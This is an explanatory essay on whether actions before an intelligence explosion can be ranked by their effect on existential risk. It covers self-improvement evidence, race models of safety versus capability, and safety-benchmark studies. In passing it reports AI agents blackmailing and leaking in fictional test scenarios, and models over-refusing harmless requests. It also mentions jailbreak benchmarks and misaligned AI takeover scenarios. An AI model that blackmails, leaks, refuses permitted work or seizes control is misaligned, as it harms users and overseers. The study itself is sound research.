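# Can actions taken before an intelligence explosion be ranked in advance by their effect on existential risk?

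## What would it mean to rank interventions by their effect on existential risk?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so progress becomes much faster. People who think one is likely enough to plan for are already trying to make it go well. Some fund research on keeping AI systems under human control, some press governments to limit computing power, and some want to spread control of AI among many countries and companies. They disagree about whether anyone can say in advance which of these efforts lower the chance of catastrophe, which raise it, and by how much.

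The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) instead lists agreements that would delay advanced AI among the ways to improve the long-term future. People who take the explosion seriously have therefore recommended both building advanced AI early and delaying it.

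Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so it includes catastrophes that people survive. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a totalitarian world regime that never ended would count as an existential catastrophe. So would a future of almost no value under a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human interests) that kept some humans alive much as people conserve giant pandas. An intervention can therefore lower the chance of extinction and still raise existential risk, for instance by giving one government enough power to stop every terrorist and also to rule forever.

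An intervention here is any use of money, work or influence meant to change how the transition to advanced AI goes. Its effect is usually measured against a baseline in which the same person wastes the same money or time. If a grant pays for work that another funder would have paid for anyway, the grant changes risk only through what that funder does with the money saved. An intervention's sign is whether it lowers or raises existential risk relative to the baseline.

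### How near an explosion is

AI systems now do a substantial part of AI research, but nobody has shown that the process can speed itself up unaided. According to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The strongest outside evidence comes from METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, which spent eleven weeks with internal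 data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. As Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. For the acceleration to be self-sustaining, progress would have to keep getting faster with no growth in researchers or computing power. According to a calibration published in September 2026, the feedback was still too weak for that.

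In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a rough calibration by multiplying three responses in a loop: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product exceeds one, each round of progress is faster than the last. They set the response of algorithms to research effort at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year, and the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many AI benchmarks. For progress to accelerate, the response of research effort to capability must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point, which is below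 that threshold, by spreading a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic engineers reported for themselves over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

That number could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true return even further below the threshold. They also think the return per point is rising, which would make the average over the whole period lower than the current return. METR's later finding doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout. METR ruled out that growth as the cause of the speed-up, but nobody has observed the pace with computing power held fixed.

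The argument for expecting an explosion rests on how fast AI labour is growing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that worldwide human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the effective number of AI researchers would grow about 25-fold a year (10-fold from cheaper running costs and 2.5-fold from more chips). Once AI research effort rivals human effort, the total would grow at roughly the AI rate, and they conclude that a century's worth of technological progress would probably happen in less than ten years.

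Sceptics answer that more research effort need not bring faster progress. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad collects cases in which good ideas became harder to find. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving on schedule only because the industry put in far more labour and capital. Thorstad also warns against extrapolating from a steep curve, citing a well-known 1960 model in which world population reached infinity by 2026. His argument is directed at the claim that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

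A few years of research at three times the usual pace would count as an explosion in the looser sense defined above, and most of his argument would still hold in that scenario.

Diminishing returns may also imply a larger role for AI than sceptics would welcome. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if ideas get harder to find and chips stay scarce, doubling overall progress takes far more than a doubling of research work. If METR's figure is right, AI must therefore already be multiplying research work by well over two. Still, Good was too confident that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because Cunningham and colleagues show that even full automation need not cause one if returns diminish fast enough or if a scarce input, such as computing power for experiments, limits progress.

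Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sorts scenarios by the return an AI gets from reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself. If returns are low, self-improvement dies out. If they are just high enough to sustain growth, the economy speeds up gradually and people have some chance to react. If they are very high, a single system could quickly pull far ahead. An intervention designed for one of these scenarios may do nothing in another, so people speak of leverage, meaning the expected effect of a given effort if a particular scenario comes true.

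People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it can agree on leverage and still rank interventions differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plan A would cut existential risk by 2 percentage points if there is an explosion and by nothing otherwise, while plan B would cut it by half a point either way. Plan A is better if the chance of an explosion exceeds 25%; otherwise plan B is. Leverage may also depend on when advanced AI arrives, which is disputed separately.

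### Risk and value

Even a perfect ranking by risk would not show which intervention does the most good. MacAskill and Assadi make the difference exact by splitting the gain in expected value from an action into two terms:

EV gain = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

Here x is the action and b is the baseline. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes the action, and Pb is the same probability under the baseline. Kx is the expected value of the future given the action and no catastrophe, and Kb is the same value under the baseline. The first term, existential impact, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the gain from making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe.

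If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action has expected value Px × Kx and the baseline has Pb × Kb. Subtracting the second from the first, then adding and subtracting Px × Kb, gives the formula's two terms. But assuming that every catastrophe is worth zero ignores that some would be worse than others, so an action that made a catastrophe less bad without making it less likely would score zero on both terms.

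Their example is a world government. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to unite. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, and so reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. Set the value of a good future under the baseline at 1. Then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95:

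- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- total: −0.04

The world government ranks above doing nothing by risk but below it by value. Whether the two rankings agree depends on the starting risk. If the government had removed a 10% risk with the same permanent 5% loss to the future, the total would have been +0.05, and the rankings would have agreed. For a loss of that size, the break-even point is a starting risk of 5%.

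MacAskill and Assadi use the example to argue against Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that, when acting for the good of all, we should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule would be sound if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, because then trajectory impact would hardly matter. They doubt that this is so. For example, groups with different values might divide the resources of space, and the value of the future could then fall anywhere between those extremes, depending on how much each group got.

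In a reply to *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that most, though not all, ways of locking in a predictably worse future would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. Such a loss is drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe, so it would already be counted in Px. The objection doesn't apply to the world government example, where the loss is only 5%, but it suggests that cases like that one may be rarer than the algebra allows. Much depends on the threshold for a "drastic" loss, which no formula determines.

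From here on, "ranking" means ranking by risk. The more an intervention raises Px, the higher it ranks, regardless of its trajectory impact. This is a narrower question than which intervention is best, but answering the broader question also requires the risk term.

### Sign, order and size

"We know that A is better than B" can mean several things, and people who argue about prediction often switch between them. The weakest meaning is that we know whether each intervention raises or lowers existential risk. A stronger one is that we know A lowers risk by more than B. The strongest is that we also know how much more.

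Some invented ranges show how these claims differ. Suppose A lowers existential risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, and B by between 0.2 and 0.8. We know that both lower risk, but not which lowers it more. Now suppose A lowers risk by between 0.5 and 5 points, and B by between 0.1 and 0.4. A certainly lowers risk more, but the difference could be anywhere from 0.1 to 4.9 points.

Someone can also rank interventions without knowing whether they raise or lower risk. For example, they might be sure that a careful team would run a certain project more safely than a careless one, but have no idea whether the project lowers risk at all. Including the baseline option "waste the money" in the ranking solves this, because options ranked above it lower risk and options ranked below it raise risk.

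How much we need to know about projects' effects on existential risk depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to forbid only harmful projects needs to know only the sign of each effect, meaning whether the project raises or lowers risk. A funder with one grant to give and two applicants who want the same sum needs to know which project would lower risk more. If one applicant wants three times as much money, the funder needs to know whether that project would lower risk by more than three times as much as the other. Splitting a large budget over many projects requires at least rough estimates of the size of each effect, and some idea of how quickly each project would run out of useful ways to spend more money. Some philosophers doubt that we can know even the signs, because they think nobody has adequate grounds for judging an action's total effects. They call this predicament cluelessness.

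### Justified beforehand, or right afterwards

A ranking of interventions is predictable if someone can justify it before the outcome is known and it does better than chance. Turning out right isn't enough, since a coin toss orders two interventions correctly half the time. A justified ranking can also be wrong in some cases. For example, a doctor has good grounds for recommending the treatment with the better trial results, even if a particular patient would have done better on the other one.

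Yudkowsky describes a prediction that was both justified and right. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking uranium and graphite. Fermi had calculated that the pile would sustain a chain reaction between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, so the team inserted neutron-absorbing rods before completing the 57th. When he later ordered a rod pulled out another twelve inches, he announced that the reaction would now climb without levelling off, and it did. Someone who had merely guessed the 57th layer would also have been right, but the guess wouldn't have justified standing next to the pile. Fermi's prediction was justified because he understood how neutrons behave. Yudkowsky thinks that people don't understand nearly as well how hard it is to improve a mind, and so can't expect to make such precise predictions about AI. He still hopes they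 can answer broader, less exact questions, such as whether self-improvement would take off at all. Similarly, it may be easier to establish whether an intervention raises or lowers existential risk than to establish by how much.

Fermi also had instruments that could show within minutes if he was wrong. Rankings by existential risk have almost no such check. Suppose an intervention cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, and humanity then survives. Survival had a 91% chance with the intervention and a 90% chance without it, so someone who began 50% confident that the intervention worked should become about 50.3% confident. If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to update. Since the outcome can't validate such a ranking, the grounds for trusting it have to come from an understanding of how the interventions work, from measurable effects along the way, and from the record of similar judgements in areas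 where outcomes can be observed.

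## Can work that lowers risk be told apart from work that raises it?

The main case for ranking interventions in advance rests on viewing the transition to advanced AI as a race. Some people do protective work, such as learning to control AI systems or securing them against theft. Others make AI more capable, and at some point it becomes capable enough to be dangerous. If humanity is safe as long as the protective work is finished before AI becomes dangerous, we can judge a project by how it changes the gap between those two dates. This requires estimating how far the project moves each date, but not forecasting the whole future.

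Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety needs 1,000 more units of work and researchers complete 100 a year, while dangerous capability needs 10,000 more units and researchers complete 1,000 a year. Both will be ready in ten years. A new project would add 10 units of safety work, so safety would be ready 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 years sooner. Some of its results would also help people build more capable AI. If this spillover is worth 50 units of capability work, dangerous AI arrives 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05 years sooner, and safety is ready 0.05 years, or about 18 days, before it. If the spillover exceeds 100 units, dangerous AI arrives before safety is ready. At 150 units, for example, it arrives 0.15 years sooner, which is 0.05 years too early.

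In general, if a project adds a units of safety work and b units of capability work, and the two fields complete s and c units a year, then

change in gap = a ÷ s − b ÷ c

and the project lowers risk if b ÷ a is less than c ÷ s. In the example c ÷ s is 10, so a project can yield nine units of capability for every unit of safety and still help. Anyone who rejects safety research because it has some spillover is applying too strict a test, at least in this model. But spillover can also take the form of a better tool. One that made all capability research 1% faster would bring dangerous AI forward by almost 0.1 years and cancel nearly all of the project's benefit.

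The same formula can also rank projects. A second project with 6 units of safety work and no spillover lengthens the gap by 0.06 years, so it ranks above the first, which does more safety work but lengthens the gap by only 0.05 years. If a longer gap always means less risk, this ranking holds even if nobody knows how much risk each extra year removes.

Research would not keep a steady pace through an intelligence explosion, and a project's effect depends on the pace near the finish. If AI has raised capability research to 5,000 units a year by then, a spillover of 150 units brings danger forward by only 0.03 years, and the project that was harmful at a steady pace now helps. If AI has also sped up safety research fivefold, the project is harmful again, though only a fifth as much. The race picture also assumes that safety work can be finished and that whoever builds dangerous AI will use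 the results. General economic growth brings both dates forward, and its effect on the gap between them is a separate dispute.

### Steering technology that will arrive anyway

Bostrom calls trying to change the gap differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against natural hazards or other technologies. He set out the principle in *Superintelligence* (2014). The introduction *Differential technological development* notes that he restated it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His later writings also count institutions, ideas and ways of organising people as technology. According to the reference entry *differential progress*, this broader definition makes the principle roughly equivalent to speeding up protective work of any kind relative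 to dangerous work.

Steering technological development could matter even if, as the usual objection holds, someone will build any feasible technology whatever one funder or government does. Bostrom accepts most of that objection. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Steering could still matter because a catastrophe, for instance, might end that effort. It could also matter because a technology's effects depend on when it arrives, who builds it and what else exists by then. The race example relies only on this second reason, since dangerous AI arrives in every version of it and only the dates change.

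Bostrom also noticed that scientists raise the futility objection against budget cuts but hardly ever against increases, though it should apply to both, since extra money is wasted if other people would do the work anyway. His reply doesn't rebut that point, so the 10 units of safety work should include only work that nobody else would have done in time. The same test applies to spillover. Researchers in a crowded field may rediscover a useful trick within months, in which case 150 units of apparent spillover could really be 15.

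Sometimes actions can be ranked by the order in which they make technologies arrive. Bostrom compares superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with advanced nanotechnology. A well-controlled superintelligence could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, but nanotechnology wouldn't protect anyone from superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 10%. If superintelligence comes first, people face only the 20% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, they face both risks, which combine to 28%. Superintelligence should then come first, whatever the exact percentages, as long as it is equally risky whenever it arrives. But Bostrom expects its risk to fall over several decades as research on controlling AI matures. If waiting until after nanotechnology halved the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the combined risk would be 19%, and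 it would be safer for nanotechnology to come first.

### Bostrom's tests for choosing problems

The last chapter of *Superintelligence* gives advice on what to work on. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thinks of a discovery as making information available earlier. The timing matters a great deal for questions about AI safety, but hardly at all for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which later people or machines will be better placed to answer. In terms of the race, a result that nobody needs until after dangerous AI arrives does not count towards the 1,000 units.

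Among urgent problems, Bostrom favours those on which extra effort would achieve a lot. A vital field might gain very little from another researcher if hundreds are already queuing for one laboratory. He also favours work of robustly positive value, which does good in many scenarios and on many moral views.

Robustness is the more important test for anyone unsure whether an intervention raises or lowers risk, but also the more disputed one. A member of the reading group objected that preferring robust projects to those with the best expected results looks like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that is usually a mistake. In the race example, suppose Project X adds 10 units of safety work and has a spillover of either 0 or 110 units, with equal odds. It then changes the gap by +0.10 or −0.01 years, an average of +0.045. Project Y adds 2 units with no spillover and gains 0.02 years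 for certain. Someone applying the robustness test would choose Y, giving up more than half the expected benefit to avoid a small possible loss, and that does look like a mistake.

The same reader suggested a better defence of the test: people may overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms. If the bad case for X is really a spillover of 210 units, X's average effect is −0.005 years, and Y is better even by expected value. Robustness can then help correct for this bias, and how much weight it deserves depends on how badly people misjudge spillover.

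Bostrom thinks strategic analysis and capacity building pass his tests. Strategic analysis includes the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could reverse our view of whether an important intervention helps or harms. Capacity building means assembling people and donors who take the future seriously and can respond when such an idea turns up. Both seem more robust than betting on one technical approach, because they keep their value if that approach turns out to be harmful. But people who join the field because of the risks may end up making AI more capable, which is also a form of spillover. Anyone who expects to find more crucial considerations should also be less sure about which interventions help and which harm.

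### Can anyone measure spillover?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to separate safety from capability. It examines whether benchmarks presented as tests of safety actually measure how capable a model is. If they do, a company could train a larger model, get higher safety scores and describe ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

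Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models twelve ability tests and calculated the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and they treated any correlation below 0.4 as low.

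| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on overseeing superhuman AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
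| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability, and that people couldn't reliably tell which half by argument. For instance, the same verbal arguments apply to all tests of resistance to misleading inputs, but an older test that uses deliberately tricky sentences correlated with capability at 0.82, while tests that use jailbreaks correlated negatively. The choice of formula can also determine whether a benchmark largely measures capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds calibration error to a second term that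 shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. It correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

These results are a reason for caution about ranking projects by reasoning alone, but they don't measure spillover from safety research to capability. Ren and colleagues tested whether more capable models score better on safety. A method for resisting jailbreaks might score well on a benchmark unrelated to capability and still speed up AI development by making products easier to sell. Training on human feedback makes models both better behaved and more useful, and specialists still dispute its net effect. Capability and safety scores could also be correlated partly because the companies that train the largest models do more safety training.

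The correlations are more useful for estimating how much safety a project adds. If a safety property improves whenever models get larger, it will probably improve without a dedicated project, so a project credited with 10 units of safety work may add only one or two. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. They also conclude that theorising about alignment is "counterproductive" as a guide to research. This goes beyond their data, because a benchmark that fails to separate alignment from capability may just be a bad benchmark of alignment.

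Those models are now old, but later work has found many of the same problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. In one widely reported test of bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so a model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. Scores on this test correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

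Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often agreed only weakly. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. The researchers caution that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several parts. But it leaves a ranking without a settled unit of safety work, because a project could show a large gain on one benchmark and a small gain on another meant to measure the same thing.

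How a model tends to behave seems less closely tied to its general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of model quality. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour as agents. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. When they enlarged the sample from 21 models to 40, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, and the data were consistent with either value.

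Small samples were misleading elsewhere too. Across seven models, two of the safety benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random seven-model samples from the same 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. One of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The safest model on it was Llama-3.1-8B, which had the second-lowest score of the 18 on a hard science test, so some of its apparent safety may be incompetence. Conversely, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

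The most encouraging evidence for differential progress comes from deliberately changing models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability far more than greater general capability would have. The safety benefit of such training therefore doesn't come merely from making models more capable.

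To estimate spillover as well, researchers would have to apply a safety method to a fixed model, measure how its abilities change, and then find out how much the published method speeds up everyone else. The first two steps are ordinary experiments, but the third requires knowing what developers would have discovered anyway and how much investment a better-behaved product attracts. None of these benchmark studies attempts the third step. So nobody can tell a project with a spillover of 90 units from one with 110, though in the race example the first lowers risk and the second raises it. A project with a plausible spillover of 5 units would still help even if the estimate were ten times too low. The effect on risk is therefore clearest for work that few capability researchers would want to use.

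### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

Even with no spillover into capability research, safety work might do harm by postponing a failure until AI is more powerful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk is a safety device, but it won't prevent the fall. It will only let her climb to a height from which the fall kills her, so you shouldn't give it to her. Their argument about AI has four premises:

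1. A safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the world to be.
3. You should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if you provide safety measures than if you don't.
4. If you expect an action to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

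Together these premises imply that nobody should provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, an apparently sound argument for an implausible conclusion, and ask which premise readers would give up. The argument doesn't apply to most safety measures outside AI, such as sterilising a scalpel, because they don't help the technology become more dangerous.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt the view of those they call optimists, who reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Safety depends on fallible programmers, regulators and off-switches, while the possible damage may have no limit. Near-perfect safety also needs fine control, like hitting the centre of a dartboard, whereas a powerful system can do harm almost at random. If AI itself provides the protection, its powers to protect and to harm might stay evenly matched on average,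 but one lapse would be enough to cause a disaster.

These are good reasons to expect failures, but not to be certain of one. If the chance of failure stays at 10% a year, a failure is certain eventually. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever having one is only about 19%. The race picture depends on a decline like this, because in it people can finish the protective work. Cappelen and colleagues assume in effect that they can't, and neither side has shown how fast the yearly risk could fall.

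The second premise is also weaker when the measure is existential risk. A fall from 200 feet is no more fatal than one from 100, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until the climber reaches a fatal height. Once AI is powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe, postponing the failure can't make it much worse by that measure, and the delay leaves more time to prevent it. The argument is therefore a problem mainly for work that protects people from today's weaker systems.

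People might also try to soften the fall by limiting the damage an AI failure does. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But they think mitigation will affect when failures happen, and that spreading failures across a wider range of power levels could be harmful even if the average level stays the same. If damage grows with the square of an AI's power, a failure at level 5 does 25 units of damage, while equal chances of a failure at level 2 or level 8 give an average damage of 34. They concede that some measures both prevent a fall and soften it, like handles fixed to the rock, and that these could be a great idea even if they let the climber go higher.

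The argument's biggest gap is that it compares only the first failures. Cappelen and colleagues give an example of this problem themselves, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If you can save only the village, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, but you should obviously still save the village. They reply that the attacks may not be independent, since destroying the village might prompt the town to protect itself. They also argue that AI that seems safe attracts money, which speeds up the development of dangerous AI. This is another form of spillover, caused by investors rather than published research.

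How much a safety measure must achieve to lower existential risk depends on how often early failures prevent later ones, which is an empirical question. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious but limited AI disaster in the next few years, and a one in five chance that such a disaster would lead people to end the danger for good. A measure that prevents the limited disaster then removes a 10% chance of a lasting solution, so it lowers existential risk only if it also cuts the chance of a later catastrophe by more than 10%. If limited disasters never change anyone's behaviour, any cut is enough. Cappelen and colleagues admit that they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks a mild failure would teach people too little and only a more serious one would make them stop.

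## Does faster or slower general progress change the risk, and in which direction?

A grant for safety research mostly affects one field, but economic growth, cheaper computers and better schools speed up almost everything, so protective and dangerous work both finish sooner. Few interventions have such broad effects, and people who agree on most of the facts still disagree about whether faster progress lowers or raises existential risk. General progress is therefore a good test of how much anyone can know in advance about an action's effect on that risk.

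### The 2013 debate about growth

*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that slower growth probably improves the chance of friendly AI (FAI), meaning AI that reliably pursues goals that are good for people. Yudkowsky expected friendly AI research to be serial, with each insight depending on an earlier one, so adding people wouldn't speed it up much. Unfriendly AI seemed easier to build from many pieces that different teams can work on in parallel, and seemed to benefit more from raw computing power. Growth pays for more researchers and more computers, so it should speed up work on unfriendly AI more than work on friendly AI. Yudkowsky would have preferred the deadline for solving friendly AI to be 2055 rather than 2035.

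He anticipated the reply that growth also funds more safety research. His argument is about whether safety research or AI research gains more, since growth funds both. He wanted to know whether a conscientious person with a chance to boost growth should take it. He didn't recommend trying to slow the world economy, which he thought would achieve little and carry its own risks.

In the discussion below the post, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the argument needs five claims to be true at once:

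- The future depends mainly on whether advanced AI turns out to be friendly.
- Advanced AI will arrive quite soon, and people are already doing the relevant work.
- Friendliness depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.
- That theory is hard mainly because the research is serial.
- A 1% boost to this year's economy noticeably changes how parallel AI research is.

Christiano gave each of these five claims at most an even chance of being true, and he put the chance that all five are true below 1%. (Five independent claims with even chances would all be true about 3% of the time.) He guessed that even if all five were true, a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only 0.002% worse, so the expected loss would be 0.00002%. He thought the benefit of a lower risk of war would be several orders of magnitude larger.

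Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was committing an "unpacking fallacy", which makes an event look improbable by listing many steps that it supposedly requires and leaving out the other ways it could happen. Before the moon landing, someone could have used such a list to conclude that it would never happen. The date of arrival seemed irrelevant to Yudkowsky. He treated the claims about goal stability and serial research as one claim, with odds of between 2:1 and 4:1 in its favour. He gave odds of 5:1 to 10:1 that the future depends on the AI's goals, and at least 10:1 that growth affects AI research. If the last odds are exactly 10:1, multiplying the three probabilities gives between 51% and 66%, over fifty times Christiano's figure.

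The gap shows how little such a list can settle, but the size of the probability matters less than it seems, because growth is harmful if its only effect is a small harmful one. Christiano conceded this, so his argument needed a beneficial effect as well.

He suggested that growth doesn't speed everything up equally. If it did, only the dates of events would change. But growth speeds up what people are trying to do, while it doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters, and it speeds up wars and accidents less than proportionally. As long as people are mostly trying to do good things, a faster-growing world should therefore reach any given technology after fewer wars and in better shape.

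Yudkowsky asked how this would help with AI. Christiano suggested that in a better educated and more peaceful world, someone deciding whether to run a dangerous system would be more likely to delay. Yudkowsky objected that faster growth wouldn't make that person wiser. They would face the same decision at the same level of science, but sooner and with less time to think beforehand.

He then put the question more clearly by asking whether the world would have been better or worse placed to build friendly AI if the economic development of 1913 to 2013 had been completed by 2003. This avoids comparing a rich society with a poor one, which most people would find easy but which isn't the choice that faster growth presents. This question doesn't settle the matter in Yudkowsky's favour, because the faster world would have had ten fewer years of deep thought about AI but also ten fewer years in which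 a nuclear war could have started. Christiano added that people wouldn't age any faster, so each person would get more education over a lifetime.

Wei Dai, another participant, illustrated the case against growth with a numerical example. Unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and researchers complete 10 a year, while friendly AI needs 2,000 and they complete 1 a year. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If growth raises both efforts by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. In both cases, researchers have by then completed only 100 of the 2,000 units of work on friendly AI, so growth doesn't change which arrives first. It only leaves less time for something new to change the ratio between the two efforts. Yudkowsky thought the most likely source of such a change was the movement of people worried about AI, which was growing faster than the economy. A commenter, owencb, called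 this the strongest argument against growth, but pointed out that economic growth might also make the movement grow faster, and didn't know how anyone could measure the size of that effect.

Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's premises about serial research and reached the opposite conclusion. If growth makes each researcher more productive without adding researchers, one person can do in sequence what several people would otherwise do in parallel. A self-driving car, for example, gives its owner more time each day to think. Growth then makes research less parallel, which helps the more serial field. Her argument applies to growth that saves people's time but not to growth that adds researchers. An intelligence explosion would add a huge number of AI researchers, but they would also help with serial work if they thought faster than people.

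### When doubling research reverses the order

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety research needs 20 more years at its present speed and dangerous capability needs 25, so safety will be ready five years early. Then the world becomes richer and research input in both fields doubles. If safety is more serial, its speed responds less to extra input. Say that safety research speeds up with the 0.3 power of its input and capability research with the 0.7 power:

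- safety: 20 ÷ 2^0.3 = 20 ÷ 1.23 = 16.2 years
- capability: 25 ÷ 2^0.7 = 25 ÷ 1.62 = 15.4 years

Both finish sooner, but safety work now finishes about ten months after dangerous AI arrives. With these exponents, a 75% increase in input is enough to make the two arrive at the same time.

Even if Yudkowsky is right that safety is more serial, growth may not have such a drastic effect. After a doubling, safety is still ready before dangerous AI as long as the two exponents differ by less than about 0.32. If safety's exponent were 0.5, it would be ready in 14.1 years, more than a year before dangerous AI.

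The difference might be in the opposite direction. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that institutions such as peer review already help people divide up work that looks serial. The commenter also expected richer societies to spend proportionally more on work with no quick payoff, which would favour safety research over commercial AI. Christiano doubted that extra people would harm understanding at all, since nobody thinks that hiring more engineers for a dam makes them less likely to understand it before they build it. Nobody in the thread had measured either exponent.

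Suppose there is also an unrelated danger, such as war, with a 0.2% chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe, and that advanced AI would end this danger if it were safe. The danger adds up to a 4.9% risk over 25 years, but only 3.0% over 15.4 years. Getting safe advanced AI 9.6 years sooner therefore avoids about 1.9 percentage points of risk.

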